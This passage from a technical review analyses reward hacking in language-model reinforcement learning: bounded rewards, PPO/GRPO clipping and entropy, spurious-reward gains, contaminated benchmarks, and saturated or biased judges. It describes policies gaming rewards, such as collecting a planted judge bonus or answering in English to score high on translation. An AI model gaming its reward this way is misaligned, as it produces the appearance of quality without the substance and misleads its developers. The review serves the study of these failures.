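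In Fu and colleagues' comparison, however, the log-sigmoid did not prevent reward hacking. The two experiments used different models, data and penalties, so the cause is unclear. One possible cause is that the log-sigmoid has no lower limit, so a few very bad answers could produce large negative rewards and disrupt training.

### Other models and algorithms

The 2026 revision of Fu and colleagues' paper adds experiments on Anthropic's helpfulness data, with four base models and GPT-5-nano as the judge. Under PPO with the raw score, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero and Llama3.1-8B's also collapsed, while PAR kept both models stable. The next table gives approximate final win rates for some other runs. A2C is an older relative of PPO that doesn't use clipping.

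| Model | Algorithm | Raw score | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | A2C | 40% | 74% |
| Llama3.1-8B | GRPO | 52% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | GRPO | 84% | 81% |

On Llama3.1-8B with GRPO, the win rate from training on the raw score fell from about 68%. PAR made the decline smaller but didn't prevent it. DPO reached about 74%. Qwen3-4B-Base showed no sustained reward hacking with either reward, so PAR had little to fix. The raw score's 3-point lead on Qwen is within the sampling error of a test on 256 prompts. Fu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's earlier training on reasoning made it less sensitive to the choice of reward.

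They also acknowledge that PAR has a limited effect on the best checkpoint of a run. A developer who trained on the raw score and stopped at the right moment would get a model about as good. PAR makes it easier to stop at a good moment, because the win rate stays high for longer and the reward levels off during that period.

Two of the authors checked the judge, GPT-5-nano, by comparing 200 pairs of answers from a PAR run themselves. They put the policy's win rate at 70.0% and 71.5%; the judge's figure was 68.5%. On individual pairs, each agreed with the judge about 75% of the time, and they agreed with each other 78% of the time. This supports the judge's averages for PAR, but the sample included no answers from the runs that collapsed. The people who proposed the method ran all of these tests.

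### Steadier training or a more meaningful reward

PAR might work because its reward keeps the policy closer to the range where the reward model's predictions are accurate, or because small, bounded rewards make training steadier. Fu and colleagues put much of their emphasis on the second explanation. PPO and A2C compute advantages with a second network, the critic, which predicts the reward that an unfinished answer will earn. Large rewards make this prediction harder, and the critic's loss was much steadier under PAR.

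Their theory adds little to this observation. They prove that the variance of the total reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With their value of 0.999, this limit is a million. But PAR's reward arrives once, at the end of the answer, and lies between 0 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 0.25. They also state in the 2025 version that the sigmoid minimises the variance of the policy gradient among all smooth increasing functions with values between 0 and 1. That can't be right, because multiplying the sigmoid by 0.001 gives another such function with a millionth of the variance.

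Some runs failed in a way that gives better evidence for the critic's role. When Gemma2-2B trained on the raw score with A2C, the proxy score first rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 while the win rate fell, which is ordinary reward hacking. Then the proxy score dropped to about 1.7. Errors in the reward model can't explain that drop, because the policy was now failing even at the objective it was trained on. PAR prevented this collapse, probably by making training steadier.

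Min-max scaling supports the same conclusion. Its reward also lies between 0 and 1, but it is a straight-line function of the score and can't be interpreted as a preference. It still achieved most of PAR's benefit in the first pass. Both methods also strengthen the KL penalty indirectly by shrinking the reward that the penalty competes with. At a score gap of 0, a given penalty counts four times as much against PAR as against the raw score, and at a gap of 3 it counts 22 times as much. This can't be the whole explanation, because when Fu and colleagues kept the raw score and raised the penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, the proxy score ended up close to PAR's but the win rate was lower.

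GRPO has no critic, so it provides a partial test of whether PAR's advantage comes from helping the critic. With GRPO, the raw score was already fairly stable on both Gemma models, which suggests that much of PAR's advantage on those models had come from helping the critic. On Llama3.1-8B, PAR's final win rate was still 10 points higher with GRPO, and this gain can't be explained by an effect on a critic.

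GRPO also weakens PAR, because it divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. Suppose three answers have score gaps of 4, 6 and 8. Their PAR rewards are 0.982, 0.998 and 0.9997, so without the division the best answer would have an advantage of only 0.007. The division raises this to 0.84, compared with 1.22 for the raw score, which removes most of the flattening that was supposed to discourage extreme scores. This matters in practice because *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes GRPO and its variants as a standard part of post-training, and still uses preference reward models for open-ended tasks that no program can check.

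The best evidence that the reward's meaning matters comes from σ(3(x − 3)), where x is the score gap, a function Fu and colleagues designed to rise slowly and level off quickly. It is bounded and centred like PAR, so it should be about as easy for a critic to learn. But it is steepest at a gap of 3, where the reward model predicts a 95% win rate, well past the point where its predictions stop being reliable. The policy learned slowly at first and later hacked the reward. The slow start complicates the comparison, because this function is almost flat at a gap of 0, where training begins. Fu and colleagues leave open how quickly the reward should rise and level off. Moving the steepest point gradually from 0 to 3, with the initial slope held fixed, would show whether hacking begins once that point passes 1.4.

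## Experiments: changing where and how PPO clips

Developers use clipping to limit how far the policy moves on one batch of answers, whereas a bounded reward limits what the policy can gain from one answer. On simulated robots, clipping often fails to do this. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* reports ratios from 0.007 to 4.5 on Ant, a four-legged robot, even though the learning rate fell steadily to zero and clipping was meant to keep the ratios between 0.9 and 1.1, the interval that performed best of those tried. The ratios grew further when the optimiser made more passes over each batch.

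The researchers then removed clipping and stopped training on a batch once the average of |r − 1| passed 0.25. This kept the ratios bounded and beat clipped PPO by a wide margin on four tasks, including Ant. Adding a similar stopping rule based on KL divergence to clipped PPO also kept the ratios bounded. On these tasks, limiting the number of steps per batch controlled the ratios much better than clipping did.

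Clipping affects few tokens in language models, which train with much smaller learning rates. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that usually less than 1% of tokens are clipped in GRPO training. In its runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, the share never passed 0.2% and averaged about 0.1%, or four tokens in an answer of 4,096. These figures don't show how far the clipped tokens' ratios had moved outside the clipping range.

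When Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, most of the clipped tokens had a probability below about 0.15 when the model sampled them, often at points where many continuations were plausible. Such low-probability tokens can also have unusual ratios before any training step. The sampling and training software assigned slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters, which made the ratio highly volatile for these tokens.

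### How each limit changes entropy

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers tends to make a model nearly deterministic. This "entropy collapse" can stall learning because the model stops trying different solutions. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, found that clipping at the upper limit contributes to the collapse by lowering entropy, while clipping at the lower limit raises entropy.

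The mechanism is easiest to see with random rewards. Suppose a coin flip gives each answer an advantage of 1 or −1. Without clipping, the updates that raise a token's probability (advantage 1) and those that lower it (advantage −1) would cancel on average. When the token's ratio has reached 1.3, clipping removes the updates that would raise its probability further but keeps those that lower it, so on average training pushes the probability back down. At a ratio of 0.7, clipping instead removes the updates that would lower the probability further, so training pushes it back up.

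The effect on entropy depends on which tokens leave the interval. Most are rare tokens, because they reach the interval's edges after a much smaller change in probability than common ones. Pushing rare tokens back down lowers the policy's entropy, and pushing them back up raises it.

This argument requires one token to dominate at most positions in an answer, as is typical of pretrained models. Park and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one token had a probability of at least 90% at 78% of positions before training and at 92% of positions after 360 steps. As a control, they trained a model with random weights, whose choices are nearly uniform. Its entropy changed by only about 0.00005 over 30 passes through the data, even with a clipping interval as narrow as 0.98 to 1.02.

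The predicted effect appeared in pretrained models. With coin-flip rewards, entropy fell in small Qwen and Llama models under the usual interval of 0.8 to 1.2, and in a small OLMo model under an interval of 0.9 to 1.1. Removing the upper limit made entropy rise in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. With true rewards, entropy fell even without an upper limit, because training also suppresses wrong lines of reasoning, but it fell less than with the limit.

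Park and colleagues' proof covers a simplified update in which every situation has its own parameters. To test a real update, they gave copies of Qwen2.5-3B the same first update with the AdamW optimiser, then a second update with neither clipping limit, only one, or both, keeping everything else identical. Averaged over 18 such comparisons, the lower limit raised entropy by about 0.0006 and the upper limit lowered it by about 0.0015. This is strong evidence that the limits caused these changes, but only for a single step.

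The upper limit may have the larger effect partly because tokens reach it sooner. A token's log probability has to rise by 0.18 for its ratio to reach 1.2, but fall by 0.22 for the ratio to reach 0.8.

### Gains from random rewards

If clipping changes a policy even when the reward contains no information, it might also change the policy's accuracy. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct. The sampling error on 500 problems is about 2 points, which is too small to explain the gain.

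Shao and colleagues attributed the improvement to a bias from clipping. Because the upper limit lets common tokens gain more probability than rare ones, random updates should strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math models often reason by writing code that they never run, and the share of answers containing such code rose from 65% to over 90% during training. The same training often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, which Shao and colleagues think is because those models reason differently.

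*Spurious Rewards* (2025) also tested the explanation by removing clipping. According to a blog summary with the same title, the gain was about 21% with clipping. There was no reliable gain with clipping disabled, or with the policy kept identical to the one that wrote the answers, so that clipping had no effect.

Chen and colleagues got a different result, with accuracy often improving without clipping and sometimes declining with it. They matched Shao and colleagues' settings (16 answers per problem, an interval of 0.8 to 1.2 and no KL penalty), but their prompt also told the model to put its final answer in a box. They also tried intervals of 0.85 to 1.15 and 0.9 to 1.1, with six runs each. Some runs failed to improve, and the successful ones reached about 70% whichever interval they used.

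These runs show that Qwen2.5-Math-7B can improve with random rewards and no clipping, but not why Shao and colleagues' unclipped runs failed to improve. Qwen2.5-Math is very sensitive to prompt format, and results vary a lot between runs with random rewards, so either prompt differences or chance could have contributed to the different results.

Chen and colleagues also argue from theory that clipping provides no useful learning signal. They calculate that, with their settings, the unclipped surrogate is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. But this compares average sizes and ignores signs. With random rewards, the unclipped updates tend to cancel, while the correction from clipping has a consistent direction. Over n answers, the sum of the random updates grows roughly as √n and the sum of a consistent bias grows as n, so a bias 17 times smaller would equal the random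 updates after about 300 answers. The runs without clipping are therefore much better evidence than this calculation.

### Whether lower entropy explains the gains

Park and colleagues suggest that random rewards affect reasoning mainly by lowering entropy. Chen and colleagues agree that clipping lowers entropy, but in their experiments lower entropy was neither necessary nor sufficient for better accuracy. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, and accuracy improved in some runs of both kinds. When they trained the model on harder problems from past AIME contests (a US competition for high-school students), clipping lowered entropy but accuracy fluctuated without improving much.

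Making a model more deterministic should help when it already favours correct answers and hurt when it favours wrong ones. That fits Chen and colleagues' finding that stronger models gained more. QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, two stronger reasoning models, improved steadily early in training on the AIME problems.

To explain this pattern, Chen and colleagues calculate how much advantage correct answers lose under random rewards. If n of the G answers to a problem are correct, true rewards would give the correct ones a total advantage of n(G − n)/G over the group's average. Random rewards remove all of this advantage on average. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct, so they conclude that random rewards harm strong models less.

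However, the average loss always equals the full advantage that true rewards would have given correct answers, so random rewards give correct answers no advantage on average, however strong the model is. The formula is also symmetric, so a model with only 2 correct answers out of 16 would lose 1.75 as well. The calculation can explain why accuracy fluctuates less in strong models, since the variance of the loss is also smaller, but it can't explain why accuracy rises.

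### Contaminated test data

Qwen2.5-Math-7B may also have seen the MATH-500 test problems during training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy rewards, describes an experiment that gave models the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a contest held after the model's release, but AIME problems are much harder, which could also explain the result.

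If the model has memorised solutions, random rewards could improve its score by making it recall them more often. But part of the apparent gain may come from the model learning to handle the chat format. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that the official chat format sharply lowers the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training, so the starting score probably understates what the model can do. The model's instruction-tuned version gained little from random rewards.

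Chen and colleagues reply that their training problems don't appear among the listed training sources for Qwen2.5-Math. But the suspected leak is in the test problems, so this doesn't settle the matter. Their results on other models are more relevant. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also have seen the test, did not gain much, while R1-Distill-Llama-8B did. However, the paper is inconsistent about whether the Llama model is contaminated. One passage describes its base and teacher models as contaminated on MATH-500, but an appendix lists Llama among the uncontaminated families.

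*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens instead of mathematics problems. Accuracy after 500 steps differed sharply depending on whether the prompts also contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Because the prompts contained no actual problems, the model can't have learned new solutions from them. This suggests that random updates can strengthen useful behaviour that the prompt brings out, although that behaviour could include recalling memorised answers.

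*Checking the Checkers* treats the dispute as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about a post by Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent gain from random rewards. The post's experiments used a learning rate one fifth as large, half the batch size, a different training set and a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer, which may be too short for some solutions.

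Experiments on a few model families can refute a general claim, such as that random rewards help only Qwen2.5-Math. They can't establish how common the gains are or what a new model will do. Counting models can also overstate the evidence. QwQ-32B comes from the same developer as Qwen2.5-Math, so the two may share learned behaviors and leaked test problems. Repeated runs on one model reduce the noise from random rewards but don't remove this overlap. A better test would compare several model families with known training data, using the same prompt and a benchmark written after all the models were trained.

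### What each remedy does to a clipped token

Standard PPO clipping removes a token's gradient once its probability ratio has moved past a limit in the direction its advantage favours. Several newer methods treat such tokens differently.

Clip-Higher, part of Yu and colleagues' 2025 training recipe DAPO, raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28. This makes little difference on one batch, since a token with a probability of 0.01 can reach 0.0128 instead of 0.012 before clipping applies. But if the token reached the limit on ten batches in a row, its probability would rise to 0.118 instead of 0.062. Yu and colleagues found that the higher limit reduces entropy collapse, as Park and colleagues' analysis would predict.

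CISPO keeps a gradient for every token but caps the ratio that multiplies it, so no token gets an extremely large weight. CE-GPPO also keeps gradients for clipped tokens, with separate coefficients for the two ends of the interval. Smoothed versions of clipping reduce the gradient gradually as the ratio moves away from 1.

Qi and colleagues' method, DPPO, removes the gradient when the policy's total variation distance from the sampling policy is too large. Its simplest form estimates that distance by the change in the sampled token's probability, so a rare token can keep its gradient even at a probability ratio of 100.

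| Method | Token that has risen far, positive advantage | Token that has fallen far, negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clipping | No gradient above 1.2 | No gradient below 0.8 |
| Clip-Higher | No gradient above 1.28 | No gradient below 0.8 |
| CISPO | Gradient with a capped weight | Gradient kept |
| CE-GPPO | Gradient scaled by one coefficient | Gradient scaled by another |
| Smoothed clipping | Gradient shrinks gradually | Gradient shrinks gradually |
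| DPPO | No gradient if the distance is too large | No gradient if the distance is too large |

These rules differ in how long a token's probability can keep moving away from its old value, and in whether rare and common tokens face similar limits. None of them pulls the probability back towards that value.

### Removing one limit at a time

Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with true rewards and removed one limit at a time. They tested it on MATH-500 and three sets of contest problems, sampling 32 answers to each problem. The table shows the average over the four test sets and the standard deviation across three training runs.

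| Clipping | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits | 38.0% ± 1.0 | 53.5% ± 2.7 |
| No lower limit | 35.6% ± 1.8 | 50.2% ± 4.7 |
| No upper limit | 38.2% ± 3.1 | 58.5% ± 2.6 |

Without the upper limit, the model solved a wider range of problems, but its average accuracy barely changed. The largest improvement was on AIME 2024, where the share of problems solved at least once rose from 26.3% to 38.2%. That contest has only 30 problems, so the increase is about 3.6 problems.

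Ordinary clipping did best on MATH-500, with an average accuracy of 75.6%, compared with 71.8% without the upper limit and 69.3% without the lower one. The standard deviation across runs was 2.0 points with both limits and 11.0 without the upper one, so at least one of the three runs without the upper limit must have gone badly.

In a wider search, Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with 15 combinations of clipping limits and tested it on grade-school problems. Models with higher entropy solved more problems at least once, but entropy had no clear relationship with average accuracy. Higher entropy is therefore useful mainly when developers can sample many answers and check them, or plan to continue training. Entropy exploded with a lower limit of 0.9 at all three upper limits they tried, but not with a lower limit of 0.85.

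Removing clipping entirely is riskier for some models than others. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained stably without it, but R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which writes longer answers, did not. In Chen and colleagues' run with random rewards, R1-Distill-Llama-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but at about step 150 its gradients exploded and its accuracy fell sharply. With clipping, the same model made similar gains and training remained stable.

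### Which updates make training unstable

Qi and colleagues looked for the updates that cause training to collapse. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy on them. Training collapsed with unclipped policy gradients, and even sooner with CISPO. DPPO reached nearly 100%. In the failed runs, the gap between the probabilities computed by the sampling software and those computed by the training software kept growing, despite a very low learning rate.

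Qi and colleagues then added the weakest restriction that would stabilise the unclipped method. They removed updates on negative-advantage tokens whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5, which made up no more than 0.5% of updates. With a threshold of 0.8, training collapsed again. They suggest that heavily penalising a high-probability token can damage what the model has learned.

This result supports the lower limit in ordinary clipping. A token whose probability has fallen by 0.5 must have a ratio of 0.5 or less, so ordinary clipping would already have removed its gradient. But the ratio has to use the probabilities that the sampling software assigned. Many training systems recompute the old probabilities with the training software and clip relative to those. A method that did this collapsed, and DPPO also collapsed when Qi and colleagues made it do the same.

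The case against ordinary clipping is that it also slows useful updates to rare tokens. Qi and colleagues started from GRPO with Clip-Higher and removed the clipping limits only for tokens whose probability under the old policy was below 0.1. Qwen3-1.7B-Base then learned substantially faster.

| Limit removed for rare tokens | Learning | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Upper only | Little faster | Stayed high |
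| Lower only | Much faster at first, then declined | Collapsed |
| Both | Fast and stable | Did not collapse |

The changes in entropy agree with Park and colleagues' findings, although the model and training data were different. The gain in speed came mainly from removing the lower limit, which is surprising because Clip-Higher relaxes only the upper one. The two results about the lower limit can both be true, because stability required limiting large falls in the probability of common tokens, while learning was faster without that limit on rare tokens. Total variation distance distinguishes these cases, unlike the probability ratio.

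### DPPO in larger experiments

Qi and colleagues also compared DPPO with CISPO and with GRPO using Clip-Higher in five larger setups, training Qwen3 models of 8 and 30 billion parameters on about 13,000 mathematics problems. DPPO learned faster than GRPO and finished with higher scores on AIME 2024 and 2025, while each of the other methods collapsed in at least one setup. A version of DPPO that tracked the 20 most likely tokens did about as well as the version that tracked only the sampled one, so the estimate of the distance that took less compute was good enough here. Qi and colleagues were testing their own method, and other settings might have helped the competing ones.

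Most of this evidence comes from problems with checkable answers, where a higher reward usually means more correct answers. In two experiments with learned reward models, on Gemma-2-9B-It and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, DPPO also raised the reward faster and further than GRPO. The trained Qwen3-4B model had a length-corrected win rate of 80.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, so it had not collapsed as Gemma2-2B did when Fu and colleagues trained it on raw scores. But changing the clipping doesn't correct a reward model's errors, so faster learning could still bring over-optimization sooner.

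## Measurements: judge scores at the top of the scale

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but not the quality of medical advice or a translation. For such open-ended tasks, many developers use a judge model's grade as the reward. As training raises the grades, the reward depends increasingly on whether the judge can distinguish good answers from excellent ones.

The judge often works from a rubric in which each criterion has a weight. It decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a user who asks for the likely diagnosis of a girl with chills, double vision and a congested optic disc. Two answers named the right condition, called it an emergency and explained the symptoms. Both earned 18 of 20 points, although only one mentioned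 the urgent scan that would confirm the diagnosis. Under a revised rubric that included the scan, the answers scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

A rubric written from the question alone tends to list what any competent answer contains. Its criteria separate bad answers from good ones, but they can't distinguish between answers that all meet them.

### Accurate overall, poor at choosing

A judge can look accurate in an ordinary test and still choose badly among similar answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 grade four answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100, then compared the grades with reference scores. The table also shows the results when the test included a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt. The last row shows the gain from picking the answer the judge graded highest, where 0% is a random choice and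 100% is always picking the best answer.

| Measure | Similar answers | With an unhelpful answer added |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with reference scores | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Correct order in pairs without ties | 67.6% | 88.2% |
| Share of the possible gain | 21.0% | 67.2% |

Even the correlation of 0.47 overstates how well the judge chooses between answers to the same prompt, because it also reflects agreement about which prompts get poor answers from every model. Differences between prompts made up 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. GRPO subtracts each prompt's average grade, which removes the differences between prompts that the judge judged better.

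Ties added to the problem. The judge used only about 20 different grades and gave two answers to the same prompt the same grade 67% of the time. Forcing the grades onto a 20-step scale changed almost nothing, as expected if the judge was already using only about 20.

A better judge helped a lot in a smaller comparison of five judges. GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and captured 69% of the possible gain, while Llama-3.3-70B had a correlation of 0.23 and captured 19%. Landesberg did not train any models on these grades, so the consequences for reinforcement learning are an inference.

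### How often judges give the top grade

In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) logged a judge's grades during training. Their policy wrote a plan for a programming problem, and a second, fixed model wrote code from the plan. Half of the reward depended on whether the code passed its tests. The other half was the judge's grade for the plan, multiplied by how much the plan raised the second model's success rate. The judge, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the top grade to 573 of 600 logged plans. The average grade was 0.990 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the other 27 plans averaged about 0.78.

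After training with this judge, the model scored 67.07% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, compared with 68.90% for the starting model, a difference of three problems. Saturation may not have caused the drop. A model trained with another version of the reward, which used a trained reward model in place of the judge but ignored the plan's effect on the success rate, scored even lower, at 65.85%. The model trained with the saturated judge also averaged 51.54% over four programming benchmarks, slightly above the starting model's 50.49%.

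If every plan gets the top grade, the reward measures only how often the code passes. The success rate without a plan is the same for every plan for a given problem, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. Training on test results alone reached an average of 52.28%, close to the result with the judge. The average was 54.89% with the trained reward model and the full reward.

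Judge scores may saturate partly because judges usually see one answer at a time. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had two strong models grade translations one at a time or in groups of two to four. The table shows how often each judge gave the top grade on seven test sets, and how often it ranked pairs of translations correctly. On the hard set, which contains idioms, slang and technical terms, the judge had to rank an expert's translation above a small model's.

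| Judge | Grading | Top grades | Correct order, average of six sets | Correct order, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Singly | 28–64% | 56.2% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | In groups | 22–40% | 70.1% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Singly | 19–47% | 51.7% | 47.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | In groups | 3–13% | 67.7% | 81.8% |

A tie counted as an error whenever one translation was better, so some of the improvement came from breaking ties. But random guessing scored only 44.7% on the hard set, so the group grades must also have contained information about quality. A mistranslated idiom can read fluently on its own but look wrong next to a correct version.

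### What GRPO does with near-ties

If every answer in a group gets the same grade, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

Near-ties cause more trouble because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has eight equally good answers, and the judge gives seven 1.00 but happens to give the eighth 0.99. The average is 0.99875 and the standard deviation is 0.0033, so the eighth answer's advantage is −0.00875/0.0033, or about −2.65.

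| Grade of the eighth answer | Standard deviation | Its advantage | Advantage of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0033 | −2.65 | 0.38 |
| 0.50 | 0.165 | −2.65 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0.33 | −2.65 | 0.38 |

The policy gets the same update whether the eighth answer lost a hundredth of a point or failed completely. Without the division, that answer's advantage would be −0.009 in the first case and −0.875 in the second.

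These groups matter most when the judge is saturated. If a judge gave 95.5% of answers the top grade, as in Han and colleagues' log, and graded each answer independently, 69% of groups of eight would receive only top grades. Another 26% would contain exactly one lower grade. If the reward came only from this judge, the policy would learn almost entirely from single lower grades, whether they reflected real faults or noise.

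Random noise makes training less efficient but tends to cancel over many groups, whereas a small systematic preference does not. Suppose the judge lowers the grade by 0.01 for 2% of the answers that end with a summary and 6% of those that don't. The average grades of the two kinds of answer differ by only 0.0004, but if both kinds are equally common, three quarters of the large negative advantages go to answers without a summary. In groups with one lowered grade, the division multiplies this preference by about 300.

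Leaving out the division keeps small differences small, and Yang and colleagues left it out when they trained their own grading model. The same change prevented overconfidence in models trained to state probabilities. It also preserves the flattening in sigmoid-shaped rewards, but it can't separate responses that the judge scored the same.

### The theorem in Chasing the Tail

Zhang and colleagues ask which of a reward's errors do the most damage. They rank the reference model's answers to a prompt by true quality, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, so the average is 0.5. A flawed reward puts the answers in a different order. Let t(u) be the true quality of the answer that the reward places at position u, also between 0 and 1. The optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(u/β), so its average true quality is

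∫₀¹ t(u) · e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1)).

The denominator makes the weights add up to 1. The KL divergence depends on how the rewards are spread out but not on which answers receive them. For a given β, reward functions that differ only in how they order the answers therefore move the policy equally far from the reference model.

The share of the weight on the top tenth of answers is

(e^(1/β) − e^(0.9/β)) / (e^(1/β) − 1),

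which is 15% at β = 1 and 63% at β = 0.1. From this exponential weighting and a set of simulated rewards, Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-optimization comes mainly from errors among the best answers.

The next table shows the calculated average true quality for two of their kinds of error. One reverses the order of answers within the top tenth, and the other reverses it within the bottom nine tenths. The last column adds a third kind, in which the worst 1% of answers get the highest rewards and all the others move down slightly.

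| β | Weight on the top tenth | Correct reward | Top tenth reversed | Bottom nine tenths reversed | Worst 1% placed at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 63% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 0.03 | 96% | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | Over 99.9% | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.37 |

Errors at the top of the scale do more harm than errors lower down only under heavy optimisation. At β = 0.1, reversing the bottom nine tenths still lowers average quality far more than reversing the top tenth. Reversing the top tenth is never catastrophic, because average quality peaks at about 0.925 and then declines towards 0.90.

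The last column shows a real collapse. The formula weights answers by their reward, which may differ greatly from their true quality. Rewards therefore have to be accurate for the highest-ranked answers, which requires both telling excellent answers from good ones and not overrating bad answers that may otherwise rank among them.

The theorem also assumes that no two answers tie, so it doesn't describe a saturated judge. Suppose a judge gave only the best 95.5% of answers the top grade. Unlimited optimisation against it would raise average quality only from 0.50 to 0.52, the average for that 95.5%. Saturation alone stops improvement but doesn't make the policy worse.

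### Rubrics refined on excellent answers

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether better rubrics for strong answers produce better models. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each question from the question alone, then read a pair of answers and revised the rubric to distinguish them. Some pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (labeled "good" in the paper) and others from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro (labeled "great"). In the longer versions, GPT-4.1 repeated the revision, each time using the two answers that scored highest under the latest rubric. The most diverse version drew its answers from 16 leading models.

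They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on each set of rubrics, using the smaller GPT-4.1-mini to check the criteria. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The accuracy columns show how often the rubric scores agreed with GPT-4.1's choice between two answers, counting ties as errors. The strong answers came from Qwen3-8B and the weak ones from the base model.

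| Rubric | Accuracy, strong answers | Accuracy, weak answers | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the question alone | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four great pairs, diverse | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

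The first rubrics' 40.3% accuracy on strong pairs could reflect ties rather than a preference for the worse answer. If they did at least as well as chance on the pairs they separated, they must have tied on at least 19% of the strong pairs. Some of the later improvement may therefore come from longer rubrics producing fewer ties. Refining on great pairs improved accuracy mostly on strong answers, as intended, but even the best rubrics remained much less accurate on them than on weak answers.

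The researchers had GPT-4.1 both write the rubrics and judge the results, so that disagreement between two models would not affect the comparison. But this means the win rates measure how well a rubric conveys GPT-4.1's preferences, which may differ from what users or doctors want.

HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria from experts, provides a more independent check. The score rose from 0.300 with the first rubrics to 0.351 with the most refined ones. The check is useful because a win rate can rise without any gain on HealthBench. When the researchers added Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to the training data of an ordinary reward model, the policy's win rate on health questions rose from 26.8% to 30.7%, but its HealthBench score stayed at about 0.30.

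Refining the rubrics delayed over-optimization but did not prevent it. In longer runs on health and finance, models trained on the first rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly on both win rates and benchmarks. Models trained on the most refined rubrics declined much later.

### Drift towards the judge's preferences

When a judge no longer separates answers by quality, its other preferences determine which answers the policy learns from. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this effect by giving a judge a known preference. They added a bonus to the grade whenever an answer had a certain superficial feature, and trained Qwen3-4B on the total. They also recorded the grade without the bonus, whereas a judge's natural biases cannot be removed from its grade.

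In six of eight settings, the policy learned to collect the bonus. Its total reward kept rising while the grade without the bonus stalled or fell. On the benchmark closest to their training task, all six models did worse than a model trained without the bonus, and four did worse than the starting model. The drift began at very different times, but it tended to start sooner when the feature already appeared more often in good answers, probably because training reinforced the two together.

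This is good evidence that a judge's preference can cause drift, since the researchers added the preference themselves. It is less informative about how fast drift occurs in practice, because natural biases may be weaker and harder to find than a fixed bonus. The grade without the bonus also came from a language model, which has its own biases.

Yang and colleagues saw a policy exploit a weakness that nobody had planted in the judge. The judge was a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained to grade translations one at a time, and they used its grades to train a translation policy. The grades soon approached their maximum. The policy had learned to write English even when asked for another language, and a separate judge's average score for translations from English into seven other languages fell from 65.7 to 8.2. Translation from Chinese into English improved, so a developer who tested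 only that direction would have missed the failure.

The grading model had learned only from Chinese–English examples, so most of these languages were outside its valid range. But a second grader, trained on the same source texts to compare whole groups of answers, raised the average score to 83.9. If even one answer in a group is in the right language, comparing the answers directly makes those in the wrong language much easier to spot.

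### Comparative grading, trained judges and refined rubrics

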